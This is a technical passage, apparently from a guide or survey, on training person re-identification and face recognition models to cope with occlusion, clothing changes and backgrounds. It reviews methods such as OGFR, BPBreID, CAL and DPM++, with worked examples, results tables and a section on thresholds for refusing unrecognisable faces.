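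A network can also learn what the obstacles used in training look like. If they are all flat grey rectangles, learning to ignore them lowers the training loss but doesn't help when a car hides part of the person. The position of the obstacles can cause a similar problem. In *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that methods that always cover the top, bottom, left or right of the image give a network too few kinds of occlusion to cope with real scenes. Their argument is about poor generalisation and doesn't show that networks identify people by the pasted obstacle.

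To check for both problems, a developer can keep some obstacles out of training. If a network trained with cars and bins does much worse with signboards and umbrellas that hide the same area, it has learned the specific obstacles it was trained on. The developer can then run the shared-obstacle test with both groups of obstacles to see whether the network is more likely to match strangers behind a familiar obstacle than behind a new one.

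Zheng and colleagues' model, OGFR, pastes obstacles at random positions and gives the network information about what they hide. Body-part software checks whether the head, arms, torso and legs are visible, which gives 16 combinations. The network learns a list of numbers for each combination and adds it to the input. On Occluded-Duke, this raised rank-1 from 65.8% to 68.5% and mAP from 58.4% to 60.3%. However, everyone whose legs are hidden gets the same added numbers, which might raise the scores of strangers with hidden legs. Only a test with matching occlusions could rule this out.

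OGFR also trains two branches together, a teacher that receives the original image and a student that receives the covered copy. One of the losses is the squared distance between their features, so the student learns to produce roughly the features that the teacher produces from the whole person. This works when visible parts predict hidden ones, as a suit jacket predicts suit trousers. But the student relies on correlations in the training data, so it can't recover hidden details that the visible parts don't predict, such as a distinctive pair of shoes.

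### Hiding the region that the network depends on most

Networks tend to learn mostly one region of an image even when several are useful. Feature dropping counters this by setting a block of the network's internal feature grid to zero during training, usually the same block for every image in a batch. The network then has to use other regions to distinguish those images.

Salience suppression picks the block deliberately. In its simplest form, the software estimates which region contributes most to the right answer, hides that region and runs the image through the network again. Training then minimises the sum of two losses:

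loss = loss(full image) + loss(image without its strongest region)

Suppose the network gives the right name a probability of 0.95 for the full face and 0.40 with the eyes hidden. The two losses are 0.05 and 0.92, so about 95% of the total comes from the face with hidden eyes. The loss on the full face keeps the network using the eyes when they are visible.

In their 2019 paper on covered faces, Song and colleagues discuss earlier work that covered the regions from which a face network drew its most distinctive features. They accept that this made the network draw more evenly on the whole face. But they object that an uncovered face still provides information about the eyes that a face in sunglasses doesn't, so the two embeddings remain hard to compare.

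*Occluded Person Re-Identification with Significance-Guided Erasure and Gating Regularization* (Ye, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combines the erasure of salient regions with channel attention, which changes how much weight each type of feature receives, and gates, which control how much of a feature passes to the next step. Channel attention or gating could raise accuracy without any erasure, so judging such a combination requires results with each component switched on separately.

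Another way to make a network use more regions is to penalise overlap. A vision transformer has several attention heads, each of which gives every patch a weight. Tan, Luan and colleagues found that the heads in the last layer gave high weights to much the same patches, and added a penalty:

penalty = ‖A·Aᵀ − I‖²

Each row of A contains one head's weights, scaled to length 1, and I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The penalty is the sum of the squared cosines between different heads, counting each pair twice. Two heads with weights (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) have a cosine of 0.96 and a penalty of 1.84. If the second head's weights change to (0, 0.6, 0.8), the penalty falls to 0.26. Adding the penalty raised mAP only slightly, from 66.2% to 66.4% with the CLIP encoder and from 61.0% to 61.8% with the standard one.

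None of these techniques distinguishes identity cues from shortcut cues. Hiding the strongest region directs training towards the face and build if that region is a red jacket, but it may direct training towards the jacket if that region is the face. The developer should therefore record which regions the software hides and repeat the changed-clothes test after training.

Some methods use "erasing" to mean nearly the reverse procedure. OGFR erases patches that lower the teacher branch's accuracy, such as background clutter, and replaces them with learned values. A small module chooses the patches and receives a reward of (p − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for the right person without erasing and p is the score with erasing. For example, a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 gives a reward of 0.5. Rank-1 accuracy was 74.3% when both branches erased patches and 76.6% when only the teacher did.

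### Comparing only the body parts visible in both images

A network trained on many obstacles may still encode some of them. Somers, De Vleeschouwer and Alahi (2022), in *Body Part-Based Representation Learning for Occluded Person Re-Identification*, try to leave obstacles out of the comparison. Their model, BPBreID, computes a separate embedding for each of up to eight body parts. It estimates the probability that each position in the feature grid belongs to the head, the torso, another part or the background. It then averages the features using these probabilities as weights, so the head embedding comes mostly from positions on the head. A part counts as visible if its highest probability anywhere in the image exceeds 0.4.

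The distance between a query and a gallery image is the average over the parts that are visible in both:

distance = Σ(v_q × v_g × d) / Σ(v_q × v_g)

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings of a part. v_q is 1 if the part is visible in the query image and 0 otherwise, and v_g is defined the same way for the gallery image. In the following example, a car hides Anna's legs in the query image, and a similar car hides Beth's legs in the gallery image.

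| Gallery image | Head | Torso | Legs | Average of all | Average of shared visible parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna, fully visible | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Beth, behind a similar car | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Without visibility scores, the matching cars put Beth ahead. With them, Anna is clearly closer. (BPBreID also includes an embedding of the whole visible person, which the example leaves out.)

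Body parts need a different training loss from whole people. Many people wear black trousers, so a loss that requires the network to name someone from the legs alone rewards any feature that helps, possibly including the pavement between them. BPBreID uses the naming loss only for its whole-body embeddings. For the parts, it uses

loss = max(0, d_same − d_other + 0.3)

where d_same is the average part distance to the least similar image of the same person in the batch, and d_other is the average part distance to the most similar image of anyone else. Because the loss averages over the parts, the legs don't have to identify anyone on their own. When Somers and colleagues added the naming loss to the parts as well, rank-1 on Occluded-Duke fell from 66.7% to 61.8%.

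The next table compares BPBreID with a standard whole-image model that uses the same type of network.

| Test set | Whole-image model, rank-1 | mAP | BPBreID, rank-1 | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occluded-Duke | 51.4% | 44.7% | 66.7% | 54.1% |
| Occluded-REID | 58.4% | 52.3% | 76.9% | 68.6% |
| Market-1501, mostly uncovered | 94.5% | 85.9% | 95.1% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain on Occluded-Duke depended on training the part maps together with the rest of the model. With fixed maps from pose-estimation software, rank-1 accuracy was only 51.6%. Somers and colleagues also report a large drop in performance when they treated every part as visible.

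Part-based matching is weak when two images have few visible parts in common. In a version with six parts, the rank-1 score for a single part ranged from 16.1% to 56.7%, and lower body parts were the least useful, so a match based on feet alone is poor evidence. The method also still relies on clothing. Comparing two torsos mostly means comparing two jackets, and when a car hides the legs, the jacket accounts for more of the measured distance between the images than it would if the legs were visible.

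### Learning which features an obstacle corrupts

Song and colleagues apply the same idea to faces with a method called the pairwise differential siamese network. They divide each aligned face into 25 blocks. Covering the outer blocks lowered accuracy by less than 0.1%, so they use only the central nine. For each of these, they feed the network pairs of images that are identical except that an obstacle covers the block in one of them. A small added module compares the two sets of features from a late layer and assigns each feature a weight between 0 and 1. Training minimises

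loss = naming loss(M × covered features) + 10 × |M × clean features − M × covered features|

where M is the list of weights and the last term adds up the absolute differences. That term favours low weights for features that the obstacle changes. Setting every weight to zero would remove the differences completely, but the naming loss would then be high because nothing would be left to identify the person.

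In use, the system has no clean copy of the covered face. Song and colleagues therefore average each block's weights over about 200,000 training pairs, set the lowest quarter to 0 and the rest to 1, and store the result as that block's mask. For each new face, a separate network locates the obstacle. If sunglasses cover three blocks, the system discards every feature that any of the three stored masks discards, and it discards the same features from the face used for comparison.

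The table shows rank-1 scores. The MegaFace test involves finding a match among more than a million other faces, and its covered version uses digital obstacles. AR includes photos of people wearing real sunglasses and scarves.

| Network | MegaFace, uncovered | MegaFace, covered | AR, sunglasses | AR, scarves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 74.40% | 51.86% | 95.14% | 96.53% |
| Further training on covered faces | 68.81% | 53.03% | 96.67% | 96.39% |
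| Stored masks | 74.40% | 56.34% | 98.19% | 98.33% |

Further training on covered faces raised accuracy by about one point on covered MegaFace images and lowered it by more than five on uncovered ones. Occlusion training can therefore lower accuracy on uncovered images much more than it did with SPT, so developers should always test on those images too. The stored masks avoided that loss because the system applies them only when it detects an obstacle.

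These scores come from searches without a threshold. As calculated earlier, discarding features from both faces can raise the false match rate (FMR) at a fixed threshold. Three stored masks can together discard up to three-quarters of the features, so anyone using the method at a gate would first need to measure its FMR on covered pairs.

During training, DPM++ predicts from each image how much weight to give each number in the person's prototype. It doesn't need face blocks or body-part labels. The loss for the weighted prototype includes a margin, because without one the network might set every weight close to 1 and still do well. In a search, DPM++ applies the query's weights to the gallery embeddings.

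Suppose Anna's query image has the embedding (2, 1, 2, 4), where the last number responds to a parked car. Her uncovered gallery image, (2, 2, 1, 0), scores 0.53, while an image of Beth behind a similar car, (−1, 2, 2, 4), scores 0.80. If DPM++ predicts weights of (1, 1, 1, 0) for Beth's image, its embedding becomes (−1, 2, 2, 0) and its score drops to 0.27, while Anna's stays the same. Weighting the query as well would raise both scores but keep Anna ahead. This may be why rank-1 stayed between 73.7% and 74.3% wherever Tan, Luan and colleagues applied the weights.

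Without SPT, the weighting and its refinements raised rank-1 on Occluded-Duke from 60.7% to 71.4% with the standard encoder, and from 71.2% to 74.3% with CLIP. Adding SPT raised these scores to 74.7% and 76.9%. The older combination of DPM and SPT also scored 74.7%, so DPM++ beats it only with the CLIP encoder. On Market-1501, DPM++ reaches 96.1% rank-1 and 91.2% mAP, slightly above DPM alone.

The published formula for DPM++ multiplies the loss for the weighted prototype by 1 − α, but the best reported value of α is 1, which would set that loss to zero. The formula and the table of settings must define α differently, so anyone reproducing the method should check this detail.

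### Telling the model which person to match

Knowing which parts are visible doesn't help if they belong to someone else. When a crop contains Anna's upper body and the legs of a passer-by, BPBreID may count the legs as visible and compare them with Anna's. More training on images with obstacles wouldn't solve this, because the picture alone doesn't show which person the operator is looking for.

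Some models therefore receive the missing information as an extra input. Tan, Luan and colleagues cite KPR, which uses keypoint prompts for crowded crops. A keypoint is a labelled location on the body, such as the left shoulder. A few keypoints on the target indicate which person the embedding should describe. An operator can mark them by hand for one query, but marking a large gallery requires pose-estimation software, which may assign a knee to the wrong person.

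Yu's survey of published methods, *Research and Performance Analysis of Person Re-Identification Methods in Occluded Scenarios*, describes two alternatives that work through training. OSRTrans mixes images of two people and supplies a mask that marks the target. FED, the feature erasing and diffusion network discussed earlier, mixes features of other pedestrians into the target's features so that the network learns to identify people despite the added features.

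A tester can check whether a model uses its prompt by searching twice with the same crowded crop, marking a different person each time. The top results should change from the first person to the second. If they hardly change, the model is not using the prompt, even if its average accuracy is high.

### Higher accuracy or less reliance on shortcuts?

Scores on images of partly hidden people are still rising. The table gives results from 2025 and 2026 on Occluded-Duke. PONet comes from *Pose guided occlusion aware network for occluded person re-identification* (2025). *COPE* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts similarity scores using an estimate of their reliability.

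| Model | Date | Rank-1 | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OGFR | July 2025 | 76.6% | 64.7% |
| PONet | 2025 | 82.9% | 71.3% |
| DPM++ | May 2026 | 76.9% | 67.2% |
| COPE | June 2026 | 82.4% | 76.4% |

Tan, Luan and colleagues describe DPM++ as outperforming previous methods, but their comparison leaves out PONet, whose published scores were already higher. The models also differ in their encoders and in the outside information they use, so the ranking doesn't show which training method is best.

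None of these figures measures shortcut reliance. The ablations for SPT, OGFR, BPBreID and DPM++ and the main results for PONet and COPE all report rank-1 and mAP. Song and colleagues come closest, because they measured how much an obstacle changes each feature in a late layer. Some features changed drastically and others hardly at all, even at the same position in the image. This shows which features the obstacle affects, but not whether those changes cause the model to match different people.

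The two-run test with coloured cars could answer that question for any of these methods. In the earlier example, rank-1 fell from 88% to 52% when the matching car colour moved from the right person to strangers. If retraining changes the scores to 90% and 84%, the gap shrinks from 36 points to 6, and the model relies much less on the car. If the scores become 94% and 58%, the model is more accurate in both runs but relies on the car as much as before. A benchmark that doesn't separate the two runs would show an improvement either way.

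### Choosing a method

Much of the choice depends on what hides people at the site and which labels the developer has.

| Main problem | Method to try first | Labels or software needed | Cost during a search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars, signs and other objects | SPT or varied pasted obstacles | Identity labels | None added |
| Only part of the body in the crop | Body parts with visibility scores | Identity labels, and pose software to label the training images | Several embeddings per image |
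| Sunglasses or masks on faces | Stored masks for covered blocks | Identity labels and an obstacle detector | Detection, and new embeddings for gallery faces |
| Other pedestrians | Prompts that mark the target | Keypoints or masks for the target | Pose software or manual marking |
| Varied obstacles, no part labels | DPM++ | Identity labels | A set of weights for each query |

When methods are equally accurate, the choice between them can depend on storage and computing needs. With eight body parts, BPBreID stores nine embeddings for each image instead of one. The stored face masks act on a layer before the final embedding, so the system must recompute the gallery embeddings for each pattern of covered blocks or prepare them in advance for common patterns such as sunglasses. DPM++ does not use outside body-part software, but its training has three stages, which Tan, Luan and colleagues ran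 on four graphics cards. Yu notes that pose and body-part models add computation when a system runs them during a search, and that they tend to miss keypoints on heavily covered people.

DPM++ and OGFR also give the network a learned code for the camera that took the image. An operator with new cameras has no codes for them, so the published scores may not apply, and the supplier should provide results obtained without the codes.

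For most sites with enough training images, pasting varied obstacles into those images is the least demanding first step because it doesn't slow down searches. If strangers behind the same obstacle still match too often after retraining, the developer can add visibility scores or learned weights. If the wrong matches mostly show the person who was standing in front of the target, the developer should try prompts before pasting in more obstacles.

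## Training models to ignore clothing, hair and background

Pasting a car over a person's legs in a training image leaves their jacket, hair and background visible, and all three still help the network identify people in the training set. A developer who knows which cue to suppress can penalise the network for encoding it, erase it from the training images, or train on images that show each person with many versions of it.

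### Training against a clothing classifier

Adversarial training adds a second classifier that tries to read the unwanted cue from the embedding. Training alternates between two steps. First, the main network stays fixed while the classifier learns to recognise the cue. Then the classifier stays fixed while the main network learns to identify people and, at the same time, to make the classifier fail. The simplest objective for the second step is

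loss = identity loss − λ × cue loss

where λ sets how hard the network works against the cue. Iodice and Mikolajczyk used a version of this that compares distances between images. With λ at 0.01, a classifier that they trained afterwards on Market-1501 embeddings named the camera 27% of the time, down from 44% (guessing gives 17%), and rank-1 stayed at about 87%. With λ at 0.1, the classifier fell to 22%, but rank-1 fell to 79.2%. The worst case was CropCUHK03, the dataset of partial images. There the strong penalty cut rank-1 from 39.6% to 15.6%, yet the classifier could still name the visible body part 53% of the time, against 56% before.

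Subtracting the loss of a classifier that predicts the cue fails when the cue is clothing. Gu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only*, give every outfit of every person its own label, so Anna's red jacket and Beth's similar one belong to different classes. Recognising the outfit then means recognising the person, so a network trained to make the clothing classifier fail also loses information that identifies people. When they tried this method on the PRCC dataset, rank-1 accuracy with changed clothes fell from 45.6% to 19.3%.

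Their clothes-based adversarial loss (CAL) therefore works only against telling apart the outfits of one person. The first step trains the clothing classifier in the ordinary way. In the second, the network minimises its identity loss plus

CAL = −Σ q(c) × log( e^s(c) / (e^s(c) + Σ e^s(j)) )

s(c) is the image's score for outfit c, a cosine multiplied by 16. The outer sum runs over the person's K outfits and the inner sum over other people's outfits. The weight q(c) is 1 − ε + ε/K for the outfit in the image and ε/K for each of the person's other outfits.

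Suppose Anna owns a red jacket and a grey coat, and the only other outfit in the collection is Beth's red jacket. A photograph of Anna in red scores 3 for her jacket, 1 for her coat and 2 for Beth's jacket. Before weighting, the loss is 0.31 for Anna's jacket and 1.31 for her coat. If ε is 1, Anna's two outfits have equal weight and the coat supplies 81% of the loss, so training mostly pulls the image towards Anna in her coat and away from Beth in red. If ε is 0.1, the coat's share falls to 18%. Gu and colleagues chose 0.1 because higher values tended to lower accuracy for people who hadn't changed clothes.

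The method needs outfit labels, but only to tell apart the outfits within each person's own images. DeepChange has no outfit labels, so Gu and colleagues used the recording date instead, and mAP still rose from 15.9% to 19.0%.

### How much clothing information CAL removes

CAL raised rank-1 with changed clothes from 45.6% to 55.2% on PRCC and from 28.1% to 40.1% on LTCC. Some of that gain probably has nothing to do with clothing. Each person in Market-1501 has only one outfit, so CAL acts there as an additional identity loss, yet it still raised mAP from 78.7% to 87.3%. When both models also used a triplet loss, which pulls images of the same person together and pushes images of different people apart, the gap shrank to 0.9 points (86.6% without CAL and 87.5% with it). On PRCC, a triplet loss without CAL reached 48.6% rank-1, so a fairer estimate of CAL's contribution there is between six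 and seven points rather than nearly ten.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether the network relied on body shape or fabric. They removed the head and feet by cutting off the top two-sevenths and bottom seventh of each PRCC test image.

| Model, head and feet removed | Rank-1, same clothes | Rank-1, changed clothes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 96.7% | 18.7% |
| CAL | 95.9% | 24.5% |

They conclude that CAL responds to the body mainly because of its shape. The improvement of almost six points supports some shift toward shape. But CAL still loses 71 points when the clothes change. Even though the camera and the day change too, a model that had stopped using fabric would be very unlikely to lose so much.

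At the end of training on LTCC, the clothing classifier still gave the right outfit a probability of 0.6 to 1 for most images, and the same person's other outfits 0.1 or less. A supplier who calls a model "clothes-adversarial" is describing how it was trained, and its embedding may still contain information about the outfit.

### Separating the person from the background

For backgrounds, the developer can use the fact that the person and the background occupy different parts of the image. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *An End-to-End Foreground-Aware Network for Person Re-Identification*, train two branches, one to name the person and one to name the camera. A small module estimates the probability Z that each position in the feature grid belongs to the person. The software multiplies the person branch's features by Z and the camera branch's by 1 − Z. The objective is

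loss = ½ × (person loss + camera loss) + average of [F × (1 − Z) + B × Z]

where F and B are the scaled responses of the person branch and the camera branch at each position. Take a position on a wall with Z = 0.1, F = 0.5 and B = 0.6. It adds 0.45 + 0.06, or 0.51, to the sum inside the average. If the person branch learns to respond less to the wall, so that F drops to 0.1, the position adds only 0.15. The finished system discards the camera branch.

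The table shows mAP as Liu and colleagues added the components one by one. The last column gives results for the network trained on Market-1501 and tested on DukeMTMC, where every background was new to it.

| Components | Market-1501 | MSMT17 | New scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 72.7% | 31.4% | 13.9% |
| Mask on the person branch | 73.5% | 33.0% | 16.1% |
| Camera branch added, without a mask | 79.3% | 41.1% | 20.3% |
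| Mask shared by both branches | 79.6% | 41.2% | 20.7% |
| Penalty for responses in the wrong place | 80.1% | 42.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the gain came from adding the camera branch, before any step connected it to the mask. Liu and colleagues explain that training the model to identify cameras makes the early layers, which both branches share, learn more textures and colours. The last two steps, which do the separating, together added about one point. The method also can't remove a camera's colour cast, which tints the person too.

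*Background Matters Too* (Huang, Azfar and colleagues, 2025) uses text descriptions to separate the person from the background. An image-captioning model generates one text about the person's appearance, clothes and accessories, and another about the background, especially anything that might block the view. The network matches image patches to the words of each text. A "diversity loss" then trains it to make the person's image and text features similar to each other and different from the background features, and likewise for the background. The total loss adds 0.5 times the diversity loss to the identity and triplet losses.

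| Components | DukeMTMC mAP | Rank-1 | CUHK03-NP mAP | Rank-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image encoder alone | 80.0% | 88.0% | 82.9% | 84.8% |
| With the text about the person | 80.0% | 90.3% | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| With the diversity loss | 80.7% | 90.4% | 84.9% | 86.3% |
| With pooling based on attention maps | 81.7% | 91.5% | 85.3% | 86.6% |

The full method raised mAP by 1.7 points on DukeMTMC and 2.4 on CUHK03-NP, of which the diversity loss contributed 0.7 and 1.8 points respectively. Huang and colleagues call the effect of the adversarial part on DukeMTMC limited, and suspect that images with several people produce poor background descriptions. The pooling step is harder to interpret because it is meant to favour words that separate person from background, but the published formula gives the most weight to words whose two attention maps are most alike.

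These gains show that the method ranks people somewhat better in ordinary tests. They could come from less reliance on background or from a better encoding of coats and bags, which the text about the person describes. Either could also explain the larger gains on images of partly hidden people (from 53.5% to 60.5% mAP on Occluded-Duke, and from 74.0% to 84.0% on Occluded-REID). The two-run test with swapped backgrounds would distinguish between these explanations, but Huang and colleagues don't report one.

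### Erasing clothes and replacing hair

A more direct approach is to edit the training images. Software that outlines body parts can limit random erasing to clothes, but erasing all the clothing also removes the body's outline, proportions and pose.

*MSP-ReID* (March 2026) therefore keeps some of the clothing pixels. If M is 1 on clothing and 0 elsewhere, and K is 1 for the clothing pixels it keeps and 0 for the rest, each pixel x becomes

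new x = (1 − M + M × K) × x

The method keeps everything outside the clothing and a random share of the clothing pixels, and turns the rest black. It leaves half the images in each batch unchanged. The remaining clothing pixels break up a jacket's pattern but preserve its shape and colour, since a random sample of pixels from a red jacket is still red. Preserving the colour may be one reason erasing contributes so little in the results below. The settings are worth checking before reproducing the method, because the formula uses the share of pixels to keep, while the best range for PRCC, 0.1 to 0.3, is listed as an "erase range".

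What fills the masked area also matters. In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that plain masking can produce unnatural training images, and fill the gaps with a mixture of blur, average colour and coarse detail from the image. They worked on object recognition, and their method would be poorly suited to clothing because blurring a red jacket doesn't remove its colour.

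*MSP-ReID* also treats hair as unreliable. An image generator redraws each head with short, medium and long hair, and the new images keep the person's label. A third component trains an attention map to focus on the face and limbs and penalizes any attention on hair. The system uses this map only in training. The training objective is a weighted sum of the identity loss, a triplet loss, the attention loss and CAL.

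| Added to CAL | PRCC rank-1 | PRCC mAP | VC-Clothes rank-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 55.2% | 55.8% | 81.4% |
| New hairstyles | 61.0% | 59.6% | 84.9% |
| Partial erasing of clothes | 56.7% | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| Attention to face and limbs | 57.7% | 57.8% | 82.2% |
| Hairstyles and erasing | 63.1% | 61.1% | 86.4% |
| Hairstyles and attention | 64.3% | 62.1% | 86.2% |
| Erasing and attention | 59.5% | 59.3% | 83.4% |
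| All three | 65.1% | 63.4% | 87.1% |

New hairstyles help most, as one would expect if CAL had relied on hair, but the tests don't prove that it did. They all use clothing-change benchmarks, and none isolates a change of hairstyle, so the extra images may help just because they add variety. A useful control would be to have the generator redraw everyone with their existing hair. The hairstyles may also vary less than their names suggest. Taken literally, the formula pastes new hair only where the old hair was, so long hair could not extend below a short haircut. The gain also depends on the dataset. On LTCC with changed clothes, the full method raised rank-1 by only 1.5 points, from 40.1% to 41.6%.

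### Showing the same person in different clothes

If the training photographs show each person in many outfits, the network cannot identify them by a single jacket and has to use other features. Such photographs are scarce because someone has to film the same people over weeks and recognise them each time. *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* (2020) provides a real dataset, Real28, with only 28 people, and a synthetic one, VC-Clothes, with 512 video game characters in one to three outfits each.

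Developers therefore generate images, and *Try Harder* (2025) lists game engines and several kinds of image generator among their tools. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe one of the better-documented generators in *Rethinking Clothes Changing Person ReID*. It separates an image into clothes, body and background, keeps the body and background, and replaces the clothes with those of another person in the training set. One network fits the clothes to the person's pose and another renders the final picture. The generator produces five new outfits for each original one. The table gives mAP on PRCC after training with different kinds of image.

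| Training images | Changed clothes | Same clothes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 45.5% | 99.1% |
| With clothing pixels replaced (SPS) | 57.2% | 96.7% |
| With images from an older generator (DG-Net) | 38.4% | 97.4% |
| With images from the new generator | 61.7% | 89.4% |
| Images from the new generator only | 59.0% | 90.2% |

Realism doesn't explain the differences, since SPS helped and DG-Net did harm even though DG-Net's images were more realistic. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better and real photographs score 12.7, DG-Net scores 26.4 and SPS 126.8. DG-Net usually failed to change the clothes. Li and colleagues count a change as successful if a re-ID model places the new image closer to the person whose clothes were used than to the original person. DG-Net succeeded in 18.6% of cases and the new generator in 84.5%.

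An image would also pass that measure if the generator had copied the lender's face or build. *Apparel-invariant Feature Learning for Apparel-changed Person Re-identification* (2020) similarly criticizes an earlier generator for not guaranteeing that the person stayed the same. An image with Anna's label but somebody else's face trains the network to ignore faces, which is worse than having no image. A developer can check for this by running a face matcher on the original and generated heads, where they are large enough.

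Li and colleagues' generator makes several images from each photograph, changing the person's clothes but keeping the original background. Even if the generated images are correct, the network could learn to match the person by the background. Pairing generated images only with originals from other cameras would avoid this.

### The cost of ignoring clothes

In a search of the last ten minutes of footage, the person is almost certainly still wearing the same jacket. If a mask or a crowd hides the face, the jacket may be the best evidence in the picture, and a model that ignores clothing cannot use it. On Gu and colleagues' cropped images, which hide the head, the baseline still found the right person first in 96.7% of searches when the clothes were unchanged. *MSP-ReID* might perform especially poorly here because it focuses on the face and limbs, and a mask and long sleeves would cover most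 of both.

Li and colleagues found that, on whole images, training with generated outfits raised mAP by 16 points when people had changed clothes but lowered it by almost 10 points when they wore the same clothes.

Mildly suppressing clothing cues may reduce accuracy only slightly. In PRCC's same-clothes test, CAL lost less than a point of rank-1 accuracy with heads removed and nothing with whole images. But the test is so easy that the baseline scores 99.8%, and the loss might be larger in a busy station where thousands of people wear dark coats.

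Li and colleagues address this trade-off by training for both tasks at once. They compute one loss from pairs in the same clothes and another from pairs in different clothes, and look for changes to the network that lower both. Adding the losses together can lower one while raising the other. Suppose the gradients, which point in the direction that raises each loss fastest, are (4, 0) and (−1, 1). Their sum is (3, 1), and a small step against it lowers the first loss but raises the second. The method instead uses the shortest weighted average of the two gradients, about (0.15, 0.77), and a small step against it lowers both losses equally. With this training, the model reached 63.8% mAP with changed clothes and 97.1% with the same clothes. Combined with CAL, it reached 67.1% and 98.9%, so most of the trade-off disappeared, at least on this dataset.

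The third reply is to keep the clothing evidence but store it separately. Iodice and Mikolajczyk trained one network to suppress the camera and another to emphasise it, and joined the two embeddings. Rank-1 on Market-1501 was 89.9%, higher than with either network alone. An operator could do the same with clothing and choose its weight w for each search:

score = (1 − w) × identity similarity + w × clothing similarity

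Suppose a camera captures Anna ten minutes after the query image with her face hidden, so her identity similarity is only 0.4, but her clothing similarity is 0.9. A stranger of similar build in other clothes scores 0.5 for identity and 0.1 for clothing. With w = 0, the stranger ranks above Anna by 0.50 to 0.40, and with w = 0.5, Anna ranks above the stranger by 0.65 to 0.30. For a search across several weeks, the operator would set w close to zero. This requires an identity embedding that excludes clothing, which CAL's results suggest is hard to achieve.

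### When another cue takes over

A network trained to ignore one cue can start relying on others, as Gu and colleagues' feature maps show. Before CAL, the maps for PRCC and LTCC highlighted mainly the face, shoes and shoulders. Afterwards they also highlighted hairstyle and body shape. Gu and colleagues regard this as success because hair isn't clothing, but *MSP-ReID* calls the same reliance on hair a shortcut. Which view is right depends on how much time separates the images, because hairstyles change.

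Training a network to ignore clothing can give hair more influence even if the network's response to hair stays the same, just as the jacket gained influence earlier when a car hid part of Anna. If the identity, jacket and hair parts of her embedding have squared lengths of 9, 16 and 4, removing the jacket part raises hair's share of the total from 14% to 31%. Further training may increase that share, since hair still distinguishes the people in the training set.

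Gu and colleagues note that people in the training images mostly wore the same shoes even when they changed their other clothes. CAL trains a model to represent a person similarly across different outfits, so it can't discourage reliance on a feature that never varies within a person. The same applies to hair if everyone was filmed within a week. Suppressing the background probably leads the model to rely on other shortcuts instead. In Huang and colleagues' examples, the attention maps highlight the coat, backpack and hair.

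A developer who suppresses one cue should therefore repeat the tests for all the others, training the models with and without suppression from the same starting weights. Suppose changing clothes used to lower rank-1 accuracy by 40 points and now lowers it by 15, while changing hairstyles used to lower it by 5 and now lowers it by 20. The model has replaced much of its reliance on clothing with reliance on hair, but a benchmark in which each person's hairstyle stays the same would show only the improvement.

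## Setting thresholds, refusing weak images and accepting a system

A face matcher computes a similarity score for any two crops, however little of a face they show, and every search has a top result, even when the person isn't in the gallery. Better training doesn't change this. For some images the system should give no answer, so that a guard can ask a traveller to lower a mask or an investigator can look for a better frame. But refusals take time to deal with, and a system that refuses enough difficult images can have very low error rates without being any better at recognising people.

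### Unrecognisable faces end up close together

Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, found a simple way to detect images that a matcher can't use. The embeddings of ruined photographs of different people gather in one place, rather than scattering along the boundaries between identities as one might expect. The researchers took 10,000 faces from a training collection, damaged 10% of them with blur, low resolution, rotation or obstacles, and clustered the embeddings. One cluster, over a hundred times larger than any other, contained the unrecognisable faces.

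Naturally poor images from a face detection dataset formed a similar cluster. The cluster included blurred, dark and covered faces, so a shared appearance doesn't explain it. Two images from the cluster were about as close as two clear photographs of one person. Two strangers can therefore match just because both images are poor, even if they aren't wearing similar masks or jackets.

Deng and colleagues measure how recognisable an image is by its distance from this cluster:

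e = 1 − ⟨f_UI, f⟩

Here f is the image's embedding and f_UI is the average embedding of the unrecognisable images, both scaled to length 1. The brackets denote the dot product, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them. An image whose embedding has a cosine of 0.7 with f_UI scores 0.3. If either image in a pair scores below 0.60, the system returns "unsure". The network needs no further training.

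The main test used single images from IJB-C, a collection of celebrity photographs and video frames. The table shows the false non-match rate (FNMR) at four false match rates (FMR).

| FMR | FNMR, no refusals | FNMR, cutoff 0.60 | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69.76% | 38.19% | 45% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45.40% | 18.85% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.47% | 11.13% | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.14% | 6.73% | 6% |

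Deng and colleagues counted every "unsure" as a non-match, so a refused genuine pair was still an error. Refusals reduced the FNMR because they allowed a lower threshold. Suppose a test has a million impostor pairs and an FMR of 1 in 100,000, which permits ten false matches. If 60 of those pairs show unrecognisable faces and score above 0.6, the threshold has to be above 0.6, so the system rejects genuine pairs that score 0.5. If the system refuses those 60 pairs, the threshold might drop to 0.4, and the genuine pairs pass. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the test permits a thousand false matches, so the 60 pairs hardly affect the threshold. This may be why the reduction in FNMR almost disappears at that rate.

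A higher cutoff removes more of the bad impostor pairs but also refuses more genuine ones. Deng and colleagues chose 0.60 using TinyFace, a separate collection of low-resolution faces, with these FNMRs:

| Cutoff | FMR 1% | FMR 0.1% | FMR 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.20% | 97.88% | 99.60% |
| 0.50 | 47.18% | 58.53% | 71.33% |
| 0.60 | 47.63% | 57.72% | 70.19% |
| 0.70 | 48.96% | 57.68% | 69.48% |
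| 0.80 | 51.78% | 58.71% | 68.20% |

The best cutoff is 0.50 at the loosest false match rate and 0.80 at the strictest, so an operator should choose the cutoff and the threshold together.

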